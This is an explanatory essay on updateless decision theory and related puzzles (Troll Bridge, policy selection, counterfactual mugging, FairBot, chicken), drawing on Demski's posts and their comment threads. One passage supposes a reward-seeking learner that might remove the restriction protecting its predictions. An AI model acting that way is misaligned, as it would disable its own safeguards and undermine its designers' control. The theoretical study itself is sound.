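Without a safeguard such as the chicken rule or exploration, an agent can reject an action merely because it has proved that it won't take that action, as in the 5-and-10 problem. Demski calls this a catch-22, because the safeguard that blocks those proofs makes the Troll Bridge proof possible.

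### Could refusing be sensible?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the logical agent's reasoning was sound. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player can move her queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. After some discussion, Demski conceded that it can be reasonable to take a foolish-looking move as a sign of more mistakes to come. That inference isn't reasonable if the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes the player expects to follow it.

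He also conceded that the logical agent might be more like the sensible player, but he didn't think this defence worked for the agent with probabilities. He seems right, because that agent can take a calculated risk and has no reason to be certain of disaster apart from the circular argument.

### Is the troll unfair?

*musings on exploration*, a LessWrong post, argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because it punishes exploration, which an agent needs in order to learn what its actions cause. The post compares exploration to a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign treatments at random to find out their effects. A troll could defeat most other methods of exploration too. For example, some learners add a bonus to an option's value for what they would learn by trying it, and the troll could blow up the bridge whenever that bonus was large enough.

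This is a good objection to the simpler problem of self-confirming pessimism. A learner that does no logical reasoning can still cross if it initially expects crossing to go well, because it never has to explore to find out. But the proof is supposed to stop agents from crossing regardless of their initial beliefs.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski uses this difference to set two requirements for a proper Troll Bridge problem. The agent must fail whatever its initial beliefs, and it must still be true in some sense that the agent "could just cross, and all would be well". A troll that punished every crossing not backed by a record of successful crossings would meet only the first requirement. No agent could build up such a record, so staying put wouldn't be a mistake.

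### Stopping before the proof

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent could avoid the proof by choosing not to think about it, periodically considering whether to stop following its current line of thought. Demski replied that this amounts to partial updatelessness about logic and has the same difficulty as choosing f. The harmful proof is short, so the agent has to stop early, but its early beliefs are too poor for it to judge reliably when to stop.

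The commenter also proposed letting the agent find the proof, go back to its earlier beliefs and mark that line of thought as forbidden. Demski objected that the agent wouldn't be truly ignorant, since it could work out what it had forgotten from the path it was now following. Even if the agent did manage to forget, forgetting could hurt it. Suppose Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers the scheme. An agent that discovers the scheme and then forgets it will probably be punished, because it no longer knows which action to take.

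A commenter on *musings on exploration* raised another possibility, that an agent might need the chicken rule to reason about its options at all, yet use that reasoning to decide not to apply the rule at the troll's bridge. Nobody in that discussion worked out the design of such an agent.

### Separating two kinds of "if"

In 2017, Demski wrote that the word "counterfactual" is loose enough to let theorists claim almost anything. By 2021, he thought the best way to get the agent across the bridge was a theory of counterfactuals, that is, of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

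*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* distinguishes the conditional estimate, which is the utility the agent expects given that it crosses, from the counterfactual estimate, which is the utility it thinks it would get if it crossed. In the most permissive theory, counterfactual estimates only have to match what happens when the agent actually takes the action. A proof that crossing earns −10 would lower the conditional estimate, but the agent could keep its counterfactual estimate at 10 and cross.

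Demski rejects this theory because it allows too much. He argues that if an agent's two estimates differ, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The agent may also never learn from its mistakes. For example, in Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and $10 in the large one, an agent that thinks the boxes' contents don't depend on its choice might take only the large box as an experiment and get $10. It would then conclude that taking both would have earned $11, and it could get no evidence from that round that this was wrong.

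So Demski wants the two estimates to agree in every situation that actually arises, but not necessarily inside a supposition. Suppose that both estimates put crossing at 10 and staying at 0. The Troll Bridge argument then breaks down:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing earns −10. Within this supposition, the conditional estimate falls to −10, but the counterfactual estimate can stay at 10.
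2. The agent acts on the counterfactual estimate, so it may be crossing because it expects crossing to be best.
3. The troll has no reason to blow up the bridge, and crossing earns 10.
4. It no longer follows that if the statement is provable, it is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The agent never finds the harmful proof, its two estimates stay equal, and it crosses for a good reason. If the troll instead punished any agent whose estimates differed within the supposition, it would punish everyone who didn't reason purely from conditional estimates. Agents who do reason that way don't cross, so no agent could cross safely, and refusing would no longer be a mistake.

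Demski had not built an agent like this. The two estimates would have to come to agree through experience, and he didn't know which rules would make that happen. One idea was to use bets that the market refunds if the agent doesn't take the action, with prices that don't respond automatically to proofs about what the action implies. He, Eisenstat and Garrabrant couldn't quickly work out how to add such bets to a logical inductor. A later commenter described another theory of counterfactuals that would get the agent across the bridge, but hadn't fully formalised it and had no account of how an agent would learn.

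The agent might also block the argument by treating proofs as less than conclusive. Demski found this unprincipled, because tying the agent's beliefs more closely to logic would generally improve them but would make the agent fail at the bridge.

None of these proposals would replace policy selection. Demski says they aren't updateless and won't deal with counterfactual mugging, so an agent that crossed the bridge might still refuse to pay Omega.

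## Can the agent keep thinking without overturning its own policy?

An agent that uses policy selection chooses its policy on day f(n). It keeps thinking long after that, but only about how to carry out the policy. This is why it still pays Omega after computing the digit. But it also means that a mistake in its early beliefs stays in the policy, however obvious it becomes later. Demski left this difficulty open in 2017, writing in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the method didn't promise the kind of insight we would want from a real solution.

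Suppose the early market puts Omega's prize at $10,000 when it is really $50. With even odds on the digit, a policy of paying loses $25 per game on average, and an agent locked into that policy pays anyway. An agent that reconsidered on day 1,000 would discover the mistake and refuse, but by then it would also know the digit. If it reconsidered using everything it knew, it would refuse on the losing side even when the prize really was $10,000, and Omega, foreseeing this, would never reward it. Compared with the locked-in agent, it would save an average of $25 per game when the prize is $50 but give up an average of $4,950 per game when the prize is $10,000.

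The agent should use what it has learned about the prize and ignore what it has learned about the digit. A policy can include an instruction to do this, such as "pay if the late beliefs put the prize above $100". But the policy will include that instruction only if it looks useful under the early market's beliefs, and it can't provide for mistakes that those beliefs don't cover.

A reflectively consistent agent could change its way of deciding but sees no reason to, whereas a locked-in agent is stable only because it can't change its policy. In 2024 Demski still knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents are reflectively consistent.

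### When an agent trusts its later self

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues offer some first theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments trust later ones to keep those properties, so that they repeat over time. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem wants to become a one-boxer.

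In their model, some actions rewrite part of the agent's policy. For example, a robot might solder its circuits so that it later responds to a certain observation in a certain way. Each of these actions has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged, such as pretending to solder. We can take any self-modifying policy, replace these actions with their twins, and write the forced responses directly into the policy. The result is an ordinary policy that behaves identically.

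The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as an ordinary policy that behaves the same way, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. The agent settles everything in one calculation, so it never really has to trust itself at another time. They want a result that respects Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for an earlier agent that can't predict exactly what the later one will do. An agent that has yet to do most of its thinking is in this position.

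The second theorem therefore covers UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time while unsure of its other choices. Such an agent has a good reason to rewrite itself if it keeps picking $10 in the $10 or $20 game, so the theorem needs a further assumption to rule out such cases. It assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. Under this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions.

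The third theorem gives the agent more of the reasoning to do. Suppose it is considering an action now that would force it to respond to a later observation in a particular way. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not force further modifications. The proof runs as follows:

1. By a finer version of the fairness assumption, the self-modification is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
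2. This can't be worth more than the best available pair, consisting of an ordinary action now and any response later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well by relying on its later self to give the best pair's response, whatever that is, as by naming the response now.
4. The agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own will also be the one that belongs to the best pair.
5. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so it knows it will give the response that looks best on its own. It therefore gains nothing by forcing a response.

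The agent has to know how its later self will decide, but not what it will do. The assumption in step 3 is still strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also require the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, but don't give a computationally practical way to do that. In an appendix, they prove a fourth theorem, a variation on the third in which the agent expects that learning one of its responses would never change which other response is best.

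### Does the later agent make the same decision?

A commenter on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a 2024 post by Demski, had already questioned the idea behind the fairness assumptions. An agent that binds its later self may produce the same behaviour as a later self that chooses freely, but the two are making different decisions, which may be evidence about different things. The commenter compares a person who programs an AI to take some action with a vastly more powerful AI that decides whether to take it a thousand years later. The person's decision is probably correlated with those of other humans, and the AI's with those of other powerful AIs. The person might not want the AI to act on correlations that the person's own decision doesn't share.

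Demski agreed that a theorem would have to assume this away. He thinks the environment should respond to an agent's policy, not to how the agent arrives at it. He treats such assumptions as sanity checks. They show that a theory behaves well in easy cases, and we then have to check whether it behaves reasonably in harder ones. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but a predictor with limited computing power may well respond to how an agent reasons, because it may be able to follow only some kinds of reasoning.

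### A terrible prior

None of the four theorems covers logical uncertainty. Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures for that case, and they begin by admitting that a logical inductor's early beliefs are "terrible" and can be almost anything.

One hope is that an agent could remain updateless and still act as if it had updated whenever that would benefit it. An example is a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. The coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first sees 20 practice tosses. If all 20 land heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is 21/22, or about 95%.

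Whether the agent should pay depends on how Omega predicts it. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after seeing 20 heads, paying is worth 100 × 1/22 − 10 × 21/22 = −$5, so the agent should refuse. With this kind of prediction, it should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Omega might instead average over all the practice results the agent could see, and pay out with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent pays. Paying after a given result then gains $50 times the probability of that result, because tails has an overall chance of one half, and costs at most $10 times that probability. The agent should therefore pay whatever it sees.

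UDT 1.1 gets both versions right without any rule about when to update. In the first version, it treats the practice tosses as evidence because its response to 20 heads doesn't affect what happens after other results. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its calculations the same way, so that a bad prior does less harm once better information comes in.

It isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. Thinking may change all of the agent's beliefs, so Demski and colleagues propose that a policy should respond to its complete state of belief. A logical inductor's beliefs are prices in a market, and a sentence listing all of them is much longer than any sentence the market has priced, so the early prices don't directly give a probability for each later state. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction adds rules for these long sentences, which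 let us interpret the inductor's revisions as ordinary updating on observations. The agent would also need sensible beliefs about what would happen if it responded to a long description in a certain way. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some such set of rules would support a theorem for UDT 1.0, which they expect would still be "woefully unrealistic". An earlier attempt by Demski and Soto produced no theorem about trust, only a version of UDT that Demski and colleagues don't consider very good.

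### Possibilities the agent hadn't thought of

Even an agent that trusts its later self completely may have left something out of its prior. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) deals with agents that become aware of new possibilities. Conditioning can't help them, because a prior assigns no probability to a proposition the agent has never conceived of. An open-minded agent forms a new prior, the one it now thinks it should have had at the start, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its plan.

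In the post's example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor that moves first, and she sees whether it swerved or went straight before she moves. A normal predictor foresees her policy and makes its best reply, while a "crazy" one always goes straight. At first, Alice has only thought of normal predictors. If she sees the predictor go straight, she starts to consider that it may be crazy.

Suppose Alice gets 1 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Suppose also that, after thinking of crazy predictors, she decides she should have given them a probability of one half from the start.

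| Alice's response if the predictor goes straight | Payoff against a normal predictor | Payoff against a crazy predictor | Average under the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The post defines two properties we might want Alice to have. She is optimal from the earlier standpoint if she follows the best policy according to the prior she now thinks she should have started with, which here means swerving. She is unexploitable if nobody can benefit themselves and harm her by making her aware of something. If she swerves, she is exploitable, because a normal predictor can go straight to make her think of crazy predictors and give way. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would otherwise have let her get 1.

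To be unexploitable, Alice must go straight, which is far worse under the revised prior, so she can't have both properties in this game. There is no conflict if she thinks the probability of crazy predictors is below 2/11, because with these payoffs going straight is then the better policy and satisfies both properties.

The post defines one version of open-mindedness for each property. In the version that guards against exploitation, the agent revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't make it exploitable. The post favours the other version, which accepts some exploitation. This seems right if the new prior is better than the old one, since Alice's original plan looked good only because she had overlooked something. Closed-mindedness isn't always possible, because an agent might discover a rule of the game that forbids the move it had planned.

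One commenter objected that agents could now act crazy on purpose to change one another's priors, which would bring back the commitment races the proposal was meant to ease. A co-author replied that others could only make the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know about anyway.

Open-mindedness doesn't guarantee reflective consistency either. The post lists three reasons why an open-minded agent might want to close its mind: reconsidering may take too much computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others may respond better to a fixed policy because it is easier to simulate. The proposal also needs a way to set the new prior. One suggestion is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged, but a new possibility may be evidence about which of the old ones is true. The post leaves logical uncertainty for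 later work.

### One coin, week after week

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski argues that an agent may need to revise its prior even if it has left nothing out. His example is like the weekly game with a digit of pi, except that Omega tosses a coin only once. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week from then on. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

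The hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first when judged by the prior. Each week of paying adds $4,950 to the policy's expected value, so a year of paying adds $257,400. An agent that loses the coin flip pays $5,200 that year, and under UDT it should continue for as long as Omega keeps asking. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for giving up so much for a heads world "that never was".

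Some readers didn't share Demski's intuition about this example. One said the game was no different from a single mugging with recurring payments, and another was happy to pay for 50 years. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition. He thought another of his examples, Lizard World, made the point better.

Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will find itself on Earth and a 50% chance that it will be in a world run by lizards. The lizards admire updating and reward any agent whose policy is to update everywhere else. If Omega's game on Earth is worth $4,950 in advance, a UDT agent will refuse to play if the lizards' reward is larger. It will still refuse after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard, because it never lowers the probability it assigns to their world. If that probability started at one in a million, a reward of about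 $5 billion would have the same effect.

A commenter pointed out that ordinary Bayesians face a similar problem, since they might avoid apples all their lives if they began with a strong belief that a god would reward them for it after death. Demski replied that an updating agent can recover, because evidence can lower the probability of such a god and feedback can correct the agent's expectations. Neither helps a UDT agent, because it decides by the prior probability alone. Another commenter suggested that lizards who punish updating might cancel out those who reward it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but he didn't expect everything to cancel.

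### Learning which prior to use

Demski considers two conditions that would let an agent learn. Let P_t be the agent's prior updated on everything it has observed by time t.

- Under "eventual learning", the agent applies UDT at time t using the beliefs P_f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. It stays updateless about recent observations and eventually updates on every old one.
- Under "learning-UDT", for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones according to P_n. This includes P_0, the original prior, so the agent is eventually a UDT agent whose prior happens to agree with its later beliefs about what to do.

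If f(t) = log₂ t and the agent's tenth observation is that the coin landed tails, the agent takes this into account from step 1,024. If Omega asks for payment at every step from the tenth onward, the agent pays 1,014 times and then stops. Demski uses eventual learning to show that applications of UDT normally assume the agent has learned which problem it faces, although UDT by itself may prevent it from learning this. He doesn't insist that rationality requires eventual learning.

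Demski would let an agent revise its prior because we don't know exactly which prior we endorse. Suppose we want a powerful AI to use the human prior and have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. We would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and discard the other.

A commenter replied that ordinary UDT can already do this, because a policy can depend on what the AI finds out. Demski answered with an example in which we don't know whether we ultimately care about rainbows or puppies. The AI thinks each is equally likely and will discover which it is. It can produce 100 units of value by making rainbows if we care about rainbows, or 90 by making puppies if we care about puppies. But each hypothesis about our values could be a "nosy neighbour", meaning that it gives just as much weight to what the AI makes in the case where the other hypothesis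 is true.

| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever we turn out to care about | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other one | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary hypotheses, the AI acts on what it learns, but with nosy neighbours it makes rainbows even after learning that we care about puppies. The commenter wasn't sure that such hypotheses made sense. Demski argued that they are mathematically possible and that a broad prior will contain plenty of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning.

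### Bargaining between cases

Demski also considers replacing the fixed prior with a bargain among the possible cases. In a small example, the agent starts with $500, Omega asks five times about the same coin, and the agent chooses how many times to pay, maximizing the product of its final wealth in the two cases. This is the Nash bargaining solution if each side gets nothing without an agreement.

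| Times the agent pays | Wealth if it wins | Wealth if it loses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, whereas an agent maximising expected money would pay all five times. This matches the intuition that a losing agent owes its counterpart in the other case something, but not everything it has. However, the losing agent gets nothing in return for its payments, so it has no reason to agree to this bargain. Demski imagines the payments as part of some larger agreement, which he hasn't worked out.

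Another commenter argued that none of this avoids the basic choice. An agent that will eventually update on a fact may be exploitable, while one that never will may be stuck with a mistake forever. Demski answered that an agent facing the same offer many times can accept some of the offers and refuse the rest. The commenter agreed but said that the agent still can't both accept and refuse any single offer. They largely agreed about what is possible, but the commenter doubted that a general theory would help, while Demski thought that theoretical work could be useful despite needing simplifying assumptions.

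### Wrong about mathematics forever

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) takes the complaint further by questioning whether consistency should be a standard of rationality. A prior that captures nothing about reality is just a mistaken belief. Ordinary Bayesians with reasonable priors tend to correct their mistakes and come to agree, but an updateless agent keeps acting on its mistakes. If it is also updateless about mathematics, it may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation.

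It is also unclear which earlier self the agent should obey. The writer spent a week talking to people who work on UDT and found no agreement. One answer is to go back as far as possible, even to before the agent existed, in case somebody examined its program when deciding whether to build it. The agent would then have to choose its commitments knowing only what pure reason can establish. Another answer is to start once the agent knows the basic facts about its world, but this raises the question of why it doesn't just make its commitments then. The writer argues that no agent has time to think of every useful commitment at once.

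The post's alternative is an evidential agent that chooses its commitments using everything it currently knows. People on LessWrong call the result "Son of EDT", after evidential decision theory. The agent should do well in Newcomb-like problems it foresees, and it can do a lot of mathematics before it commits to anything. But if it is free to modify itself from its first moment, it may bind itself while it still knows almost nothing. It also won't pay an Omega it didn't foresee. The writer accepts that this isn't a clean theory and suspects there may be no better one. A solution within UDT would need a prior under which nearly every commitment looks bad until the agent becomes smart, and nobody has constructed one.

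In the comments, one reader didn't want to defend UDT overall but thought the possibility of a multiverse where every mathematical structure exists was a strong reason for something like it. The cases an agent has ruled out would then be real somewhere, and the reader thought the hypothesis was too simple to dismiss. The writer gave hypotheses of this kind a probability of about one third but expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to work out whether they were true. Even if the multiverse exists, an agent needs a prior to determine how much each part of it matters.

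Another commenter questioned the picture of a single agent that ignores what it knows. In UDT as usually understood, an ignorant, abstract agent chooses the policy, and the thing that acts in the world merely carries it out. The commenter preferred to treat them as separate agents, with the knowledgeable one deciding when to take the ignorant one's advice. The knowledgeable agent could then disregard a commitment based on bad mathematics. The commenter had no satisfactory formulation of this idea, which would need to include a reason for the knowledgeable agent ever to take advice to pay Omega.

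### Could an agent learn to be updateless?

All these proposals have the agent calculate its policy from its beliefs. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski suggests that agents may need to learn how to act in a more fundamental way. He had come to doubt designs in which the agent learns only beliefs and a fixed rule turns them into actions.

A learner could try out whole policies over longer and longer trials and increasingly use the one with the best results. If Omega tosses a new coin every round, the learner earns more over long trials of paying than over long trials of refusing, so it ends up paying without calculating anything from a prior. But this requires situations to recur, and an animal or a company can't start over to try another policy. It also fails if Omega reuses the result of a single toss every round, because a learner on the losing side would see only losses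 from paying and would learn to refuse.

To learn faster, an agent has to work out which of its actions contributed to a reward. Demski compares this with learning to predict, where the observed outcome shows which way to adjust the forecast. But an agent that acts at time 12 and gets a reward at time 32 may not know that the two are connected, and it never sees what reward another action would have brought. It therefore needs a model to fill in what it can't see, such as an estimate of the reward to expect from each situation.

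Demski conjectures that learning to act always requires a model of this kind, and that having a model always makes an agent myopic in some way. If both are true, no learning process encourages an agent to use all of its influence. His evidence is that even an agent based on a logical inductor, which makes very weak assumptions about the world, fails when it can simulate its predictor. Policy selection fixes that failure, but he thinks we can find a problem where any particular version is "not updateless enough". He argues from a few examples and offers no proof. He called all this "pretty out there" and didn't claim to believe it with high probability.

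He mentions evolution as a possible exception. It selects whole organisms by how well they reproduce, so it needs no model to assign credit. But he thinks evolution is myopic too, and an organism can't use the same method to learn within its own lifetime.

The conjecture also bears on whether an agent would modify itself. A learner of the kind Demski describes has one part that aims at accurate predictions and another that aims at reward, and the reward-seeking part must not interfere with the predictions. If the whole agent cared only about reward, it might want to remove this restriction, and it could then lose its ability to learn.

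Vanessa Kosoy is more optimistic about infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning she developed with a researcher who posts as Diffractor. Demski credits Diffractor with at least some progress on reconciling UDT with learning. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. When the agent updates, it sets aside the cases it has ruled out but keeps a record of the utility at stake in them.

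In counterfactual mugging, the set includes one distribution for each prediction Omega might have made. The theory assigns infinite reward to any case where the prediction is wrong, so the worst case is always one where Omega is right. After seeing tails, the agent still counts the $5,000 in expected value that a policy of paying had from heads, and subtracts $50 for tails. It values paying at $4,950 and refusing at $0, so it pays.

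Kosoy and Diffractor proved that this way of updating is dynamically consistent. Kosoy makes the broader claim that an agent that faces such problems repeatedly will learn to do as well as UDT would. This claim can hold only for hypotheses the agent can learn, which excludes worlds where one early mistake does permanent damage. It can also fail if a predictor responds to what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. The agent never discards its record of ruled-out cases, so a hypothesis like Lizard World could influence it for as long as it runs. The consistency theorem is about observations, so it doesn't supply the early beliefs about mathematics that policy selection needs.

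## What happens when several agents select policies?

Omega, the troll and the predictor in Newcomb's problem respond to the agent's policy by a fixed rule. An agent that knows the rule can work out what each policy would earn and adopt the best one. This is harder when the other party is also selecting a policy, because each agent's best choice depends on what the other chooses, and neither has chosen yet. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that neither UDT nor policy selection gives us a good way to think about such cases.

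### Chicken

Alice and Bob play chicken, with the payoffs from the last section and 0 for each driver if both swerve.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | Both get 0 | Alice gets −1, Bob gets 1 |
| Alice goes straight | Alice gets 1, Bob gets −1 | Both get −10 |

Suppose Bob updates, so he finds out Alice's policy and then picks his best reply. If Alice has fixed the policy "never swerve", Bob loses 1 if he swerves and 10 if he goes straight, so he swerves and Alice gets 1. Demski says UDT agents have the upper hand over updating agents in games like this, because they can bully others and commit to ignoring bullies.

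Alice needs to decide before Bob only in what Demski calls logical time, which means that Bob's reasoning treats her decision as settled. If she chooses her policy after a short run of a logical inductor, Bob can repeat the calculation and learn her choice, even if he acts a year before she does.

If Bob is updateless too, he has the same reason to commit to never swerving, and they crash. This can happen even if neither driver is reckless. Suppose each assigns probability p to the other having already committed to going straight, and expects an uncommitted driver to give way to a committed one. Committing is then worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Waiting is worth −p, if two drivers who both wait also both swerve. So committing is better whenever p is below 10%. If both drivers put p at 5%, they both commit, expecting to gain 0.45, and crash, getting −10 each.

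An agent that considers its influence on other agents' policies is less myopic than a player in a Nash equilibrium, who takes those policies as given. In the game of chicken, though, Alice benefits from this only if Bob doesn't do the same. Demski compares two UDT agents to people who try to coordinate by writing down their decisions simultaneously, without seeing each other's. This is a bad way to coordinate, but UDT agents work this way because they choose their policies before observing anything.

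### A race to know less

According to Demski, a UDT agent wants the option of moving first in every game. The option can't hurt, because the agent can decide early to decide later. It wants to announce its commitments before anyone else does, so that the others have to react. But it also wants to understand how they will react, and it has to study this without updating on what it finds. Demski describes two such agents as racing "to make the most uninformed decision".

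To win the race, an agent has to make a more complicated decision with less thought. Each driver in chicken has two actions, so there are four rules for responding to the other driver's action, 16 for responding to whichever of those four rules the other driver adopts, and 65,536 for responding to whichever of those 16. An agent that wants to shape its opponent's policy has to search these larger sets. It also has to decide early and in a simple way, or its opponent won't be able to foresee the result and respond to it.

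A commenter on Demski's post thought that, in the game of chicken, UDT could defend itself against an opponent that deliberately turns into a madman who never swerves. The UDT agent could crash into the madman on purpose, and a smart opponent would foresee this and stay sane. The commenter's formal version looks for proofs of what each action would earn and takes the action with the highest payoff it can guarantee. It swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will.

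Another commenter asked how a human should play against this agent if it had enough computing power to simulate the human. The human should go straight, because the agent will discover this and swerve, and the first commenter agreed that the human would win. To crash on purpose, the agent would have to prove that its opponent is going straight and still not treat this as a fixed fact. That requires being updateless about logic, which the first commenter's version is not.

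### Which equilibrium are they in?

Chicken has one equilibrium in which only Alice swerves, another in which only Bob does, and a third in which each driver goes straight 10% of the time and gets −0.1 on average. Alice can't tell which one she is in from the theory of the game alone. Most accounts of how players arrive at an equilibrium rely on real or imagined repetition. In fictitious play, for example, each player imagines a series of rounds and responds to what the other has done so far. An updating agent can also draw on experience with similar opponents. A UDT agent chooses its policy without any of this, so Demski thinks it is much less able to tell which equilibrium it is in.

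Learning from repeated play creates a different problem, since a player can use one round to influence later ones. This is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* says the game shows that people who rationally pursue their own interests may all end up worse off than people who don't. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who play only once will both defect and get 1 each.

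If the game repeats indefinitely and the players are patient, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any betrayal. But the same threat can sustain many other arrangements. For example, Alice might always cooperate while Bob defects in every third round. She averages 2 and he averages about 3.67, and she accepts this because she would get only 1 if he always defected. According to the folk theorem, almost any arrangement can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves. Permanent defection is an equilibrium too. So repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely, and Demski says that the algorithms people know how to write have trouble avoiding the bad equilibria.

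Some readers doubted that a better theory could help. One argued that no player is best at games with several players, since the best strategy depends on who else is playing. Another added that this is easy to show when players aim for different equilibria. Demski replied that he wasn't looking for a strategy that beats everyone. A single agent that is unsure about its environment also has no strategy that works in every environment, but decision theory still defines which one is best given its uncertainty. He wants an equally satisfying account of games that treats other agents as part of the world, with no special rules for reasoning about them.

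### FairBot and the grim trigger

Theorists had hoped that UDT agents would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by reasoning about each other. The usual model is FairBot, a program that reads the other player's program, cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement "Both programs cooperate." If S is provable, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. The programs' axioms prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S. Each FairBot therefore finds its proof and cooperates. No agent can exploit FairBot by defecting, because sound axioms won't prove that a defector cooperates.

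FairBot seems to cooperate by logic alone, without learning anything about its opponent. Demski offers another interpretation, based on how logicians calculate what such programs do. The calculation goes in rounds, and in any round, "provable" means "true in every earlier round". Round one has no earlier rounds, so everything counts as provable and FairBot cooperates. After that, it cooperates as long as the other player has cooperated in every earlier round. Against a program that always defects, FairBot defects from round two onwards, and this settled behaviour is what it does in the actual game.

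In repeated games, this strategy is called grim trigger. The player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. On this interpretation, FairBot runs a simple learning algorithm on imaginary rounds, and one of the best models of cooperation between UDT agents depends on a kind of updating.

Demski presents this as an analogy that is "far from a proof of anything". He wants to extend it to agents with uncertain beliefs by treating an expectation as a summary of how similar situations turned out earlier in logical time. But such an agent responds only to overall statistics, whereas a player in a repeated game can respond to a particular round. Demski finds this mismatch frustrating and isn't confident that the analogy is good. Even if the analogy holds for FairBot, it doesn't rule out some other way for agents to coordinate without learning.

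### Being slightly nicer than the other player

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski had been more hopeful about the prisoner's dilemma. He didn't know what policy selectors would do, but he thought they might plausibly adopt a policy he called NicerBot. An agent following this policy uses its late beliefs to estimate the probability that the other player will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability.

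Matching the other player's probability gives them a reason to cooperate, because they get back as much cooperation as they offer. Agents need the small extra amount because two agents that only match each other could stay at any level, including zero. If each adds one percentage point, two agents that start at 40% move to 41%, then 42%, and eventually reach 100%.

But two NicerBots are not in equilibrium. Suppose the payoffs are as above and Bob is a NicerBot that adds one percentage point. If Alice always cooperates, so does Bob, and she gets 3. If she cooperates 99% of the time, Bob still always cooperates, and she averages 3.02. Her last percentage point of cooperation gains her nothing, so she would rather withhold it. Bob can reason the same way. Demski thought play might bounce around near full cooperation, but he gave no proof that it would stay there.

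The late beliefs also cover many mathematical facts that have nothing to do with the game, and both agents can use them as a shared signal. Two drivers in chicken might agree that Alice swerves if some distant digit of pi is even and that Bob swerves otherwise. If each expects the other to comply, neither gains by deviating, and their payoffs average 0 without a crash. This is called a correlated equilibrium, and Demski expected games between policy selectors to resemble correlated equilibria more than Nash equilibria. A shared signal doesn't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect.

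He also expected the outcome to change dramatically if the agents had different stopping functions. Suppose Alice chooses her policy on day 10 and Bob chooses his on day 1,000. Bob's market may correctly predict Alice's policy by then, so he would be responding to a policy she had already committed to. In chicken, Alice could win just because she chose earlier, with less developed beliefs.

### Commitment races

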